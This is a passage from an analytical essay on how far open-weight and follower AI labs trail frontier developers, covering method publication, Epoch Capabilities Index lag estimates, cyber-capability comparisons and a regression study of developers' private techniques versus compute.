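DeepSeek has benefited from other developers' papers too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company switched to Muon, an optimizer that an independent researcher had published in 2024 and Moonshot had tested on larger models. It also adopted Hyper-Connections, published by researchers at ByteDance. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, whereas Hyper-Connections keep several running totals and mix them at every layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers, because repeated mixing can amplify the numbers. It fixed the problem by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to add up to 1. DeepSeek published both the failure and the remedy, so other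 labs can avoid a mistake that they might otherwise discover only in an expensive run.

Developers reuse open data as well. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on datasets released by Nvidia, along with Ai2's Dolma 3 and other public collections. AMD pretrained Instella-MoE on 7.1 trillion tokens from open collections. After post-training, the model averaged 73.2 on AMD's tests, compared with 72.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In 2022, by Cottier's estimate, the lack of public data and training code had delayed EleutherAI by about three months, whereas a group building a similar model today could download both.

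### What followers' papers can't replace

Followers that publish everything mainly help the labs behind them, because they have to discover a hidden method themselves before they can publish it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a leader hides a method that a strong follower needs four months to discover and a weaker one needs twelve. Either could learn it from a paper in one month. If the strong follower publishes as soon as it has the method, the weaker one gets it after five months. The leader's secrecy then delays the weaker follower by four months instead of eleven, but it still delays the strong follower by three.

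*DeepSeek-V4* puts DeepSeek's model about three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then reverse-engineer it. It dates the latest cycle, in models that carry out long tasks such as programming, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Fully open projects tend to lag further behind. In 2025, Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo's developers, estimated that open-source models were about 18 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder.

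Age matters less for some kinds of information. A good method for balancing experts or removing duplicate web pages can remain useful for years, and DeepSeek kept V3's balancing method in V4 with few changes. Followers need information about new kinds of reinforcement learning tasks sooner, because the leaders can keep extending their advantage until others have built similar tasks.

Followers also haven't published both the training method and the data for any model near the frontier. DeepSeek describes how it trained its largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and says it used 33 trillion tokens, but it hasn't released that data. Ai2 released the training data for Olmo 3 Think, but pretraining that model took only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

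Another weakness is that Ai2 relied partly on distillation for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. A recipe that uses a stronger model's answers doesn't explain how to build the stronger model, and it would be less useful if the leading labs stopped selling access. But R1-Zero showed that the dependence is only partial, and other developers can now distill from open-weight models, whose makers can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

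Followers' papers are therefore a good substitute for the leaders' papers on architecture and training software. They are a weaker substitute on data for very large models, and they can't save the first follower the time it spends discovering a new method.

### Leaders can read the papers too

Leading labs can use anything that followers publish, and they usually have more chips to use it on. If latent attention lets every developer serve a model with less memory, a leader with ten times a follower's computing power keeps that tenfold advantage. Some techniques save proportionally more in larger training runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods favors labs with little computing power by much, since large labs also follow the academic literature and can easily copy open models.

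Publishing by followers may then speed up both groups without shortening the lag between them. Followers would still have better models sooner than if nobody had published. But the leaders can learn from DeepSeek's papers without publishing their own improvements, and because they also keep their architectures secret, outsiders can't tell how much they have used from those papers.

### The supply in late 2026

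The second group depends on companies whose release policies can change. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source the way forward for AI. Two years later, Meta's Muse Spark was a closed model, and AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* lists it with those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Meta planned to "eventually" offer open versions of its next models, and that Alibaba was showing signs of moving toward closed releases. Alibaba was still releasing some weights, however, and the AMD report, published in September, lists its Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight. Baidu moved the other way with ERNIE 4.5, dropping its commitment to closed models and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

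A company can also keep releasing weights while explaining less about them. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named the sources of the first Llama's training data and the share from each, but gave only broad categories for Llama 3.1. Moonshot and Zhipu still publish reports on their models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their 2026 reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.

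New developers have joined both groups. The American company Arcee released weights for Trinity Large, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) argues that businesses need models they can inspect and run themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose training datasets and code anyone can download. Nvidia and AMD have a reason to keep publishing data and methods, because they sell chips and can profit when more organizations train models.

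Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the best-known fully open developer, left in March 2026 to work on larger models. The chair of Ai2's board told GeekWire that the cost of open research at extreme scale was "extraordinary" and that such research was hard to do inside a nonprofit. GeekWire also reported that Microsoft then hired Farhadi and several key researchers. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting that summer where researchers worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs.

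Ai2 does have money for infrastructure. Its *Open by design* (2026) announced the first computers from a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. In October, Ai2 released software for training large mixtures of experts, which could help it or others build bigger open models. In November, it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, for studying how abilities develop during training. These models are valuable to researchers, but they won't show a follower how to match a leader's best system.

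Government policy could also affect the supply, since many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other labs could therefore keep using V3's techniques even if the controls take effect. The exemption gives less protection to methods that Chinese labs haven't published yet, which followers elsewhere would miss most.

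## How far behind followers have been, year by year

DeepSeek followed o1-preview after 130 days, while Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4 with a model that anyone could download. Such delays depend heavily on who tried and when they started. For a broader picture, several organizations have measured lags across many models. Most of them combine test results into one score per model, then calculate how long followers took to reach a score the leaders already had.

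### How the ECI works

No single test can track progress over several years. The best models now get nearly everything right on tests that were hard in 2023, and the models of 2023 would have gotten nearly everything wrong on tests that are hard now. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links easy and hard tests through the models that have taken both. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

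score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. As in a reward model, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Epoch AI then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and an a of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 would score 73% and one with a capability of 142 would score 35%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same a, they would score 27% and 7%. Though the scores differ, both pairs imply the same eight-point gap in capability.

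The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using more than 50 benchmarks to score 168 models released since January 2023. Scores shift slightly whenever it adds new results.

### Turning a score gap into months

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Its ECI was 152.7, which was 8.6 points below the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3. The leaders had passed 152.7 on November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 153.4. The best model in October, GPT-5 Pro, had 150.5. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged the leaders by 210 days, or about seven months.

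Other reasonable rules give different answers for the same model:

| Where the count starts | Leading model that sets the date | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the last leading model that GLM-5.2 beat | GPT-5 Pro, October 7, 2025 | 8.3 months |
| First leading model to score at least as high as GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6.9 months |
| First leading model to score more than one point higher | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months |

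A one-point difference means little, since GLM-5.2's score could plausibly be anywhere from 149 to 160. Epoch AI therefore used an even more lenient rule in its May 2026 analysis of open-weight models. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up with a leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

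The gap averaged eight points over those months. The leading score rose by about 1.3 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, an eight-point gap is about six months of progress, which matches the stricter estimate.

The choice of index can matter even more than the choice of rule. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the rule in the table's second row to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The same rule gives twice that lag on the ECI.

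### How long the leaders stayed ahead

GPT-4 had the highest ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. The next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days. Seventeen models have led since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks each.

These figures understate how long each company led, because a model also loses the top spot when its own developer releases a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it. Together, OpenAI's first reasoning models led for more than six months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March 2025. Labs also release models more often than they did in 2023, which shortens each model's time at the top even if rivals catch up no faster.

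### Estimates of the lag, 2024–2026

In November 2024, Epoch AI compared open and closed models on individual benchmarks and estimated that the best open models were about a year behind, with lags of five to 22 months depending on the benchmark. Its October 2025 analysis used the ECI and found a shorter average lag since January 2023, of 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). There was no measurable gap between Llama 3.1 405B and the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

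Chinese models were further behind, trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The shortest was four months, about the time DeepSeek took to follow o1-preview with R1. The lag then grew again, and in late 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

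The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had estimated its own lag in reasoning at three to six months. V4 Pro's ECI score supports CAISI's estimate. It is 149.7, just below the score of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have both estimated how far open models lag in hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat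 the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

The latest warning came in late November, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

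| Date of estimate | Followers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Open models, individual benchmarks | About 12 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
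| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | Chinese models | Could reach 9 months | Ahmed |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the estimates concern different followers. Epoch AI's four-month average tracks whichever open model is best on each day, while CAISI's eight-month estimate is for DeepSeek alone. The October 2025 average also included Meta's models, which shortened the measured lag for open developers as a group but not for Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek's V4 Pro, scored 151.4 on the ECI, which puts it five months behind by the rule in the second row of the GLM-5.2 table.

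Epoch AI also calculated that average using only the performance levels that open models had already reached, so it left out levels they had not yet reached, however long ago the leaders had reached them. The May 2026 analysis measured the gap day by day and included those levels. The rise from three and a half months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

Small errors in a score also produce large errors in the estimated lag when the leaders are improving slowly. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the top score rose by only about four points. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored between the two, was 16 months behind if compared with GPT-4 but only one month behind if considered level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

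The size of the gap also depends on the kind of task, as results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind those two models. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published joint tests of its hacking ability, which gave a very different impression.

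One of these tests used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than the public can get them to do.

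Developers can train for well-known public tests, which makes their models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suspects this is the reason. Government testers sometimes find less progress than ECI scores indicate. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scores seven points higher on the ECI, almost as much as the whole gap between open and closed models, though the two scores' margins of error overlap.

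Even an accurate test score may not reflect how useful a model is. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue. Judged by usefulness, open models were further behind in early 2025 than the ECI suggests, and have since gained ground.

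### Gaps given as percentages

Press reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Stanford's 2025 AI Index measured the gap using ratings from Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors vote on models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 8.0% to 1.7%.

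These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. The top ratings were around 1,400 in early 2025, so a 1.7% lead was about 24 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the lead from 1.7% to 1%. A small percentage can also go with a long lag. GLM-5.2's ECI was only about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro's, but the model was still about seven months behind.

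### Did lags grow after the leaders stopped publishing?

If withholding methods had slowed followers a lot, they should have taken longer to match GPT-4 and later models than to match GPT-3. The table combines the delays from the earlier case studies with dates for GPT-5 based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Leading model | What OpenAI published about its methods | Match by another lab | Match by an open-weight model |
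|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Detailed paper | 7 months (DeepMind) | 23 months (Meta) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Almost nothing | 9–12 months (Google, Anthropic) | 14 months (DeepSeek) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | General approach | 4 months (DeepSeek) | 4 months (DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Very little | 3 months (Google) | 8 months (Moonshot) |

Open-weight developers caught up faster after the leading labs stopped publishing detailed papers. They took 23 months to match a model with a detailed paper, and between four and 14 months to match the three without one. Other leading labs took somewhat longer to match GPT-4 than DeepMind took to match GPT-3, as would be expected if secrecy slowed them, but they matched OpenAI's later models in three or four months. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that secrecy alone added a year or more to every lag.

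They can't rule out a smaller effect. The table has only one model from before the change, from a time when few companies were trying to build anything like it. The ECI doesn't help, because it starts in 2023 and so covers almost only the period of secrecy. The matching rule alone can change an estimate by two months, so a delay of that size could easily go unnoticed.

Above all, the table can't show how long followers would have taken if the leaders had published their methods. DeepSeek might have followed o1-preview in two months if OpenAI had explained its method. In that case, secrecy doubled the lag, even though that lag was the shortest for any open-weight model. The longer open-weight lag for GPT-5 doesn't show that secrecy had begun to slow followers either, because leading labs were by then not only disclosing less but also spending far more on chips.

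### Other explanations for the trend

Some other changes during the same years shortened the lags and could have hidden a real effect of secrecy. Others lengthened the lags or distorted the measurements.

- Followers could increasingly start from someone else's open-weight model, as Ai2 did when it built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1.
- Researchers changed employers and took unpublished knowledge with them. xAI, for instance, hired people from OpenAI and DeepMind before it caught up with GPT-4.
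- Secrets leaked. Rivals could read an unconfirmed outline of GPT-4's design four months after its release.
- Followers could train on the leaders' outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.
- American export controls probably lengthened Chinese labs' lags by limiting their supply of chips. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American labs, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, with Chinese ones that economize on computing and may give up some performance to do so.
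- Training aimed at public benchmarks raised followers' scores by more than their abilities, so the true lags may be longer than the measured ones.
- Leaders don't release all their best models, and the measured lag begins only when they do. OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 seven months before its release, so Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year after GPT-4's release but nearly 19 months after the end of its training. A lab that holds its models back for longer will seem to have a smaller lead, even if its rivals are no closer to matching what it has already built.

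## Statistical estimates of what private techniques are worth

A leader may be ahead because it knows more or because it has spent more on chips, and a lag in months can't distinguish between the two. Comparing many models statistically can help, since a developer with better private methods should have models that score higher than its rivals' models trained with the same amount of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

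### The data and the regression

Mertens and colleagues at MIT used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and corrected them for lucky guesses. Most of the scores came from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open-weight models. They calculated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, after collecting the token counts by hand from papers and web pages. Many of the models share their pretraining, since 770 of those on the leaderboard are versions of 211 pretrained models.

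They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms are possible reasons why one model does better than another:

- β log₁₀(c) is the effect of training compute, c. The estimate of β is 0.789, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.
- δ is shared progress, which is the same for all models released in the same period. There are three periods of nine to twelve months each.
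- ν is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". It is the same for all of a developer's models, whatever their date. Ten major developers have their own effects, and small developers are the baseline, with an effect of zero.
- ε is whatever remains, which is specific to the model.

### From a developer effect to a compute factor

Multiplying a model's compute by M raises its log-odds by β log₁₀(M). An effect of ν is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

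M = 10^(ν/β).

Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so by this estimate a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score (10^(1.407/0.789) ≈ 60). For shared progress, the effect for the last period is 0.692, so by the same conversion, reaching a given score took about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor |
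|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 |

The estimates for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to show that these labs had any advantage. The 95% range for OpenAI's factor runs from 0.2 to about 550. The conversion also magnifies errors in β. Microsoft's factor would be 27 if β were one standard error higher, and 227 if it were one standard error lower.

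Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute, developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. A lab has access to its own secrets, so differences this large must come from something else, such as how it fine-tuned each model or the model's intended use.

### The frontier and small models

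Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain two changes over the period. The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Major developers also became able to score at least 15% with smaller models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. The table gives each term's contribution to the change in log-odds.

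| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, more compute could account for the entire improvement. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, while the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects is equivalent to only about a twofold difference in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. For the small models, private techniques mattered slightly more than shared progress.

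The contrast is partly a result of how Mertens and colleagues chose the models. The best model at any time is likely to have used a lot of compute, and the smallest model to pass a threshold is bound to be efficient. But there are also practical reasons for private techniques to matter more in small models. Developers can repeat experiments more easily at that size, and a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs, whereas the best model has no better one to learn from. Mertens and colleagues tested whether developers of larger models were less efficient in general. The estimate suggested that they were, but it was not statistically significant.

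### Errors in the compute figures

The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their compute, so the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. The site puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, even a GPT-5 that had continued OpenAI's old pattern of growth would have needed only 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model-specific effect changes from −1.3 to −0.5, which would make GPT-4.5 look less inefficient.

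When Mertens and colleagues left out the 16 models, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%. Compute still contributed the most to its improvement over Llama 2, at 1.5. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, nearly 20 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴. They seem to have counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of only the 37 billion active ones.

By Epoch AI's figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. If β stays at 0.789, the extra compute accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 total improvement in log-odds implied by the scores. (The study's table gives a total of 2.5, but its parts add up to 1.2.) On this rough correction, better methods and data account for almost three-quarters of the improvement. The conclusion that the frontier advanced mainly through compute therefore depends heavily on guesses about closed models.

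The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. Correcting it could multiply DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 by as much as 18 if all its models were as sparse as V3, but some were dense.

### What a developer effect includes

A developer effect covers everything that lets a company get better scores from the same compute, including its data, its engineers' skill and its use of other companies' models. Microsoft's Phi models are well known for being trained on text written by stronger models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating such text with GPT-4o used about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Estimates of training compute usually leave this out, along with the much larger amount of compute used to train GPT-4o. Part of Microsoft's factor of 60 may therefore come from OpenAI's work.

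A developer effect may also come from methods that aren't secret, because the regression can't distinguish an unpublished method from a published one that few others have adopted. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest factors, yet both have released the weights of many models, and Nvidia also publishes a lot of its training data.

The developer effect is also an average over two and a half years. If a lab discovers a method that makes its models ten times as efficient, and everyone else works it out six months later, most of the gain would be counted as shared progress or as model-specific effects, even though the secret was very valuable during those six months. If several labs hide the same method and each discovers it independently, their developer effects could be identical even though secrecy delayed them all.

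Labs also choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can distort estimates of progress. If labs with better methods also train on more data, a regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data. If they train on less data because they can compete without it, the regression overstates the benefit of the methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true efficiency gain of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was -0.5.

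Whitfill was criticizing an earlier study that assumed all labs were equally efficient at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on that study, accepts that this assumption is "clearly false" and that the resulting growth rates could be up to nine times too high. The developer effects in the MIT study remove lasting differences between labs, but not temporary ones. If labs save their largest training runs for their most promising recipes, β will be too high and all the compute factors too low.

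### Comparison with other estimates

No outside group appears to have replicated the MIT study yet, but several have estimated how quickly developers as a whole become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability score C, and related it to training compute F by

C = k ln(F) + b,

where b is the quality of the model's methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama, because those models share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. This reduces the problem that Whitfill described. They also left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the teacher's. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

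e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The estimate is very sensitive to k. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20.

The MIT study's 7.5-fold gain works out to about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, but nearly all of it came between the first and second periods. Other estimates are higher. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year.

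Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tracked the most efficient model at each level of capability, whoever made it, so its figure includes private techniques. Mertens and colleagues removed the developer effects first. Their data on the smallest models that could score 15% are closer to MIRI's measure. The compute required for that score fell 50-fold among major developers and 8,000-fold among all developers in at most 26 months, or at least 6-fold and 63-fold a year. These rates nearly span MIRI's range.

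Progress looks slowest when data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyzes a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible. Participants document every record, so secrecy plays no part. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data.

A few direct comparisons help show how much one developer's private methods are worth, which these rates don't. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. This suggests that OpenAI was more efficient than xAI in mid-2025, whereas the MIT study's uncertain estimates for earlier models put xAI slightly ahead.

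Like the MIT study, Epoch AI concluded that better methods can't easily make up for a shortage of chips. It based this partly on economic research on spillovers, which found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by only 2–3%. However, market value is a very indirect measure of what a firm learns from its rivals.

### Reasoning models and other tests

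Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included the models, frontier progress depended less on training compute in their results, though compute was still the largest factor. Their sample ends in March 2025, before most large-scale reasoning training. That August, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

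That tenfold saving is as large as OpenAI's developer factor in the MIT study. OpenAI withheld the details of the method that produced it, but DeepSeek and others had matched the method within about four months, so most of the saving would not show up in a developer effect averaged over several years.

Estimates based on a single exam may also understate how much private techniques improve particular skills. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with hard math problems, developer effects played a somewhat larger part, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Programming could show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the study, but an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

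### Converting a compute factor into months

A compute factor can be turned into a rough delay. If a follower's compute and efficiency together grow by a factor of g each year, an advantage of M takes it

12 × ln(M) / ln(g) months

to overcome. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, g is 30. The MIT study's developer effects make OpenAI about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, an advantage that would take 5.4 months to overcome. A follower that could get no more chips, and so improved only through efficiency, would need about ten months.

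If the developer effects were accurate, these would be rough upper limits on the time that papers from OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek, because papers would not have passed on all of OpenAI's data or experience. The limits are only rough because DeepSeek might have gained more by combining OpenAI's methods with better ones of its own. But OpenAI's effect is not statistically significant, and counting only the active parameters of DeepSeek's models could eliminate or even reverse the difference between the two companies.

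## What it costs to rediscover a withheld technique

The regressions in the previous section compare finished models, which differ in many ways. A controlled experiment changes only one technique, so it can show how much compute a follower wastes by not knowing that technique.

### Compute-equivalent gain

If a developer needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss with an old method and half as much with a new one, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. More generally, if the old method takes compute C and the new method gives the same result with C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

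The gain can depend on scale. On a graph with compute on a logarithmic axis, each method has its own curve of falling loss. If the two curves are parallel, the gain is the same everywhere. If the new method's curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, as in this invented example:

| Compute with the old method | With a parallel curve | Gain | With a steeper curve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
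| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 2 | 1.25 × 10²³ | 8 |

A follower can find the first kind of gain with cheap experiments. Cheap experiments understate the second kind, and may miss it altogether.

### Adding and removing single techniques

For *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each. They added one published technique at a time and counted how many steps the model needed to match the original's final loss.

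| Technique added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding each token's position) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a chip) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention (stores fewer keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
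| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

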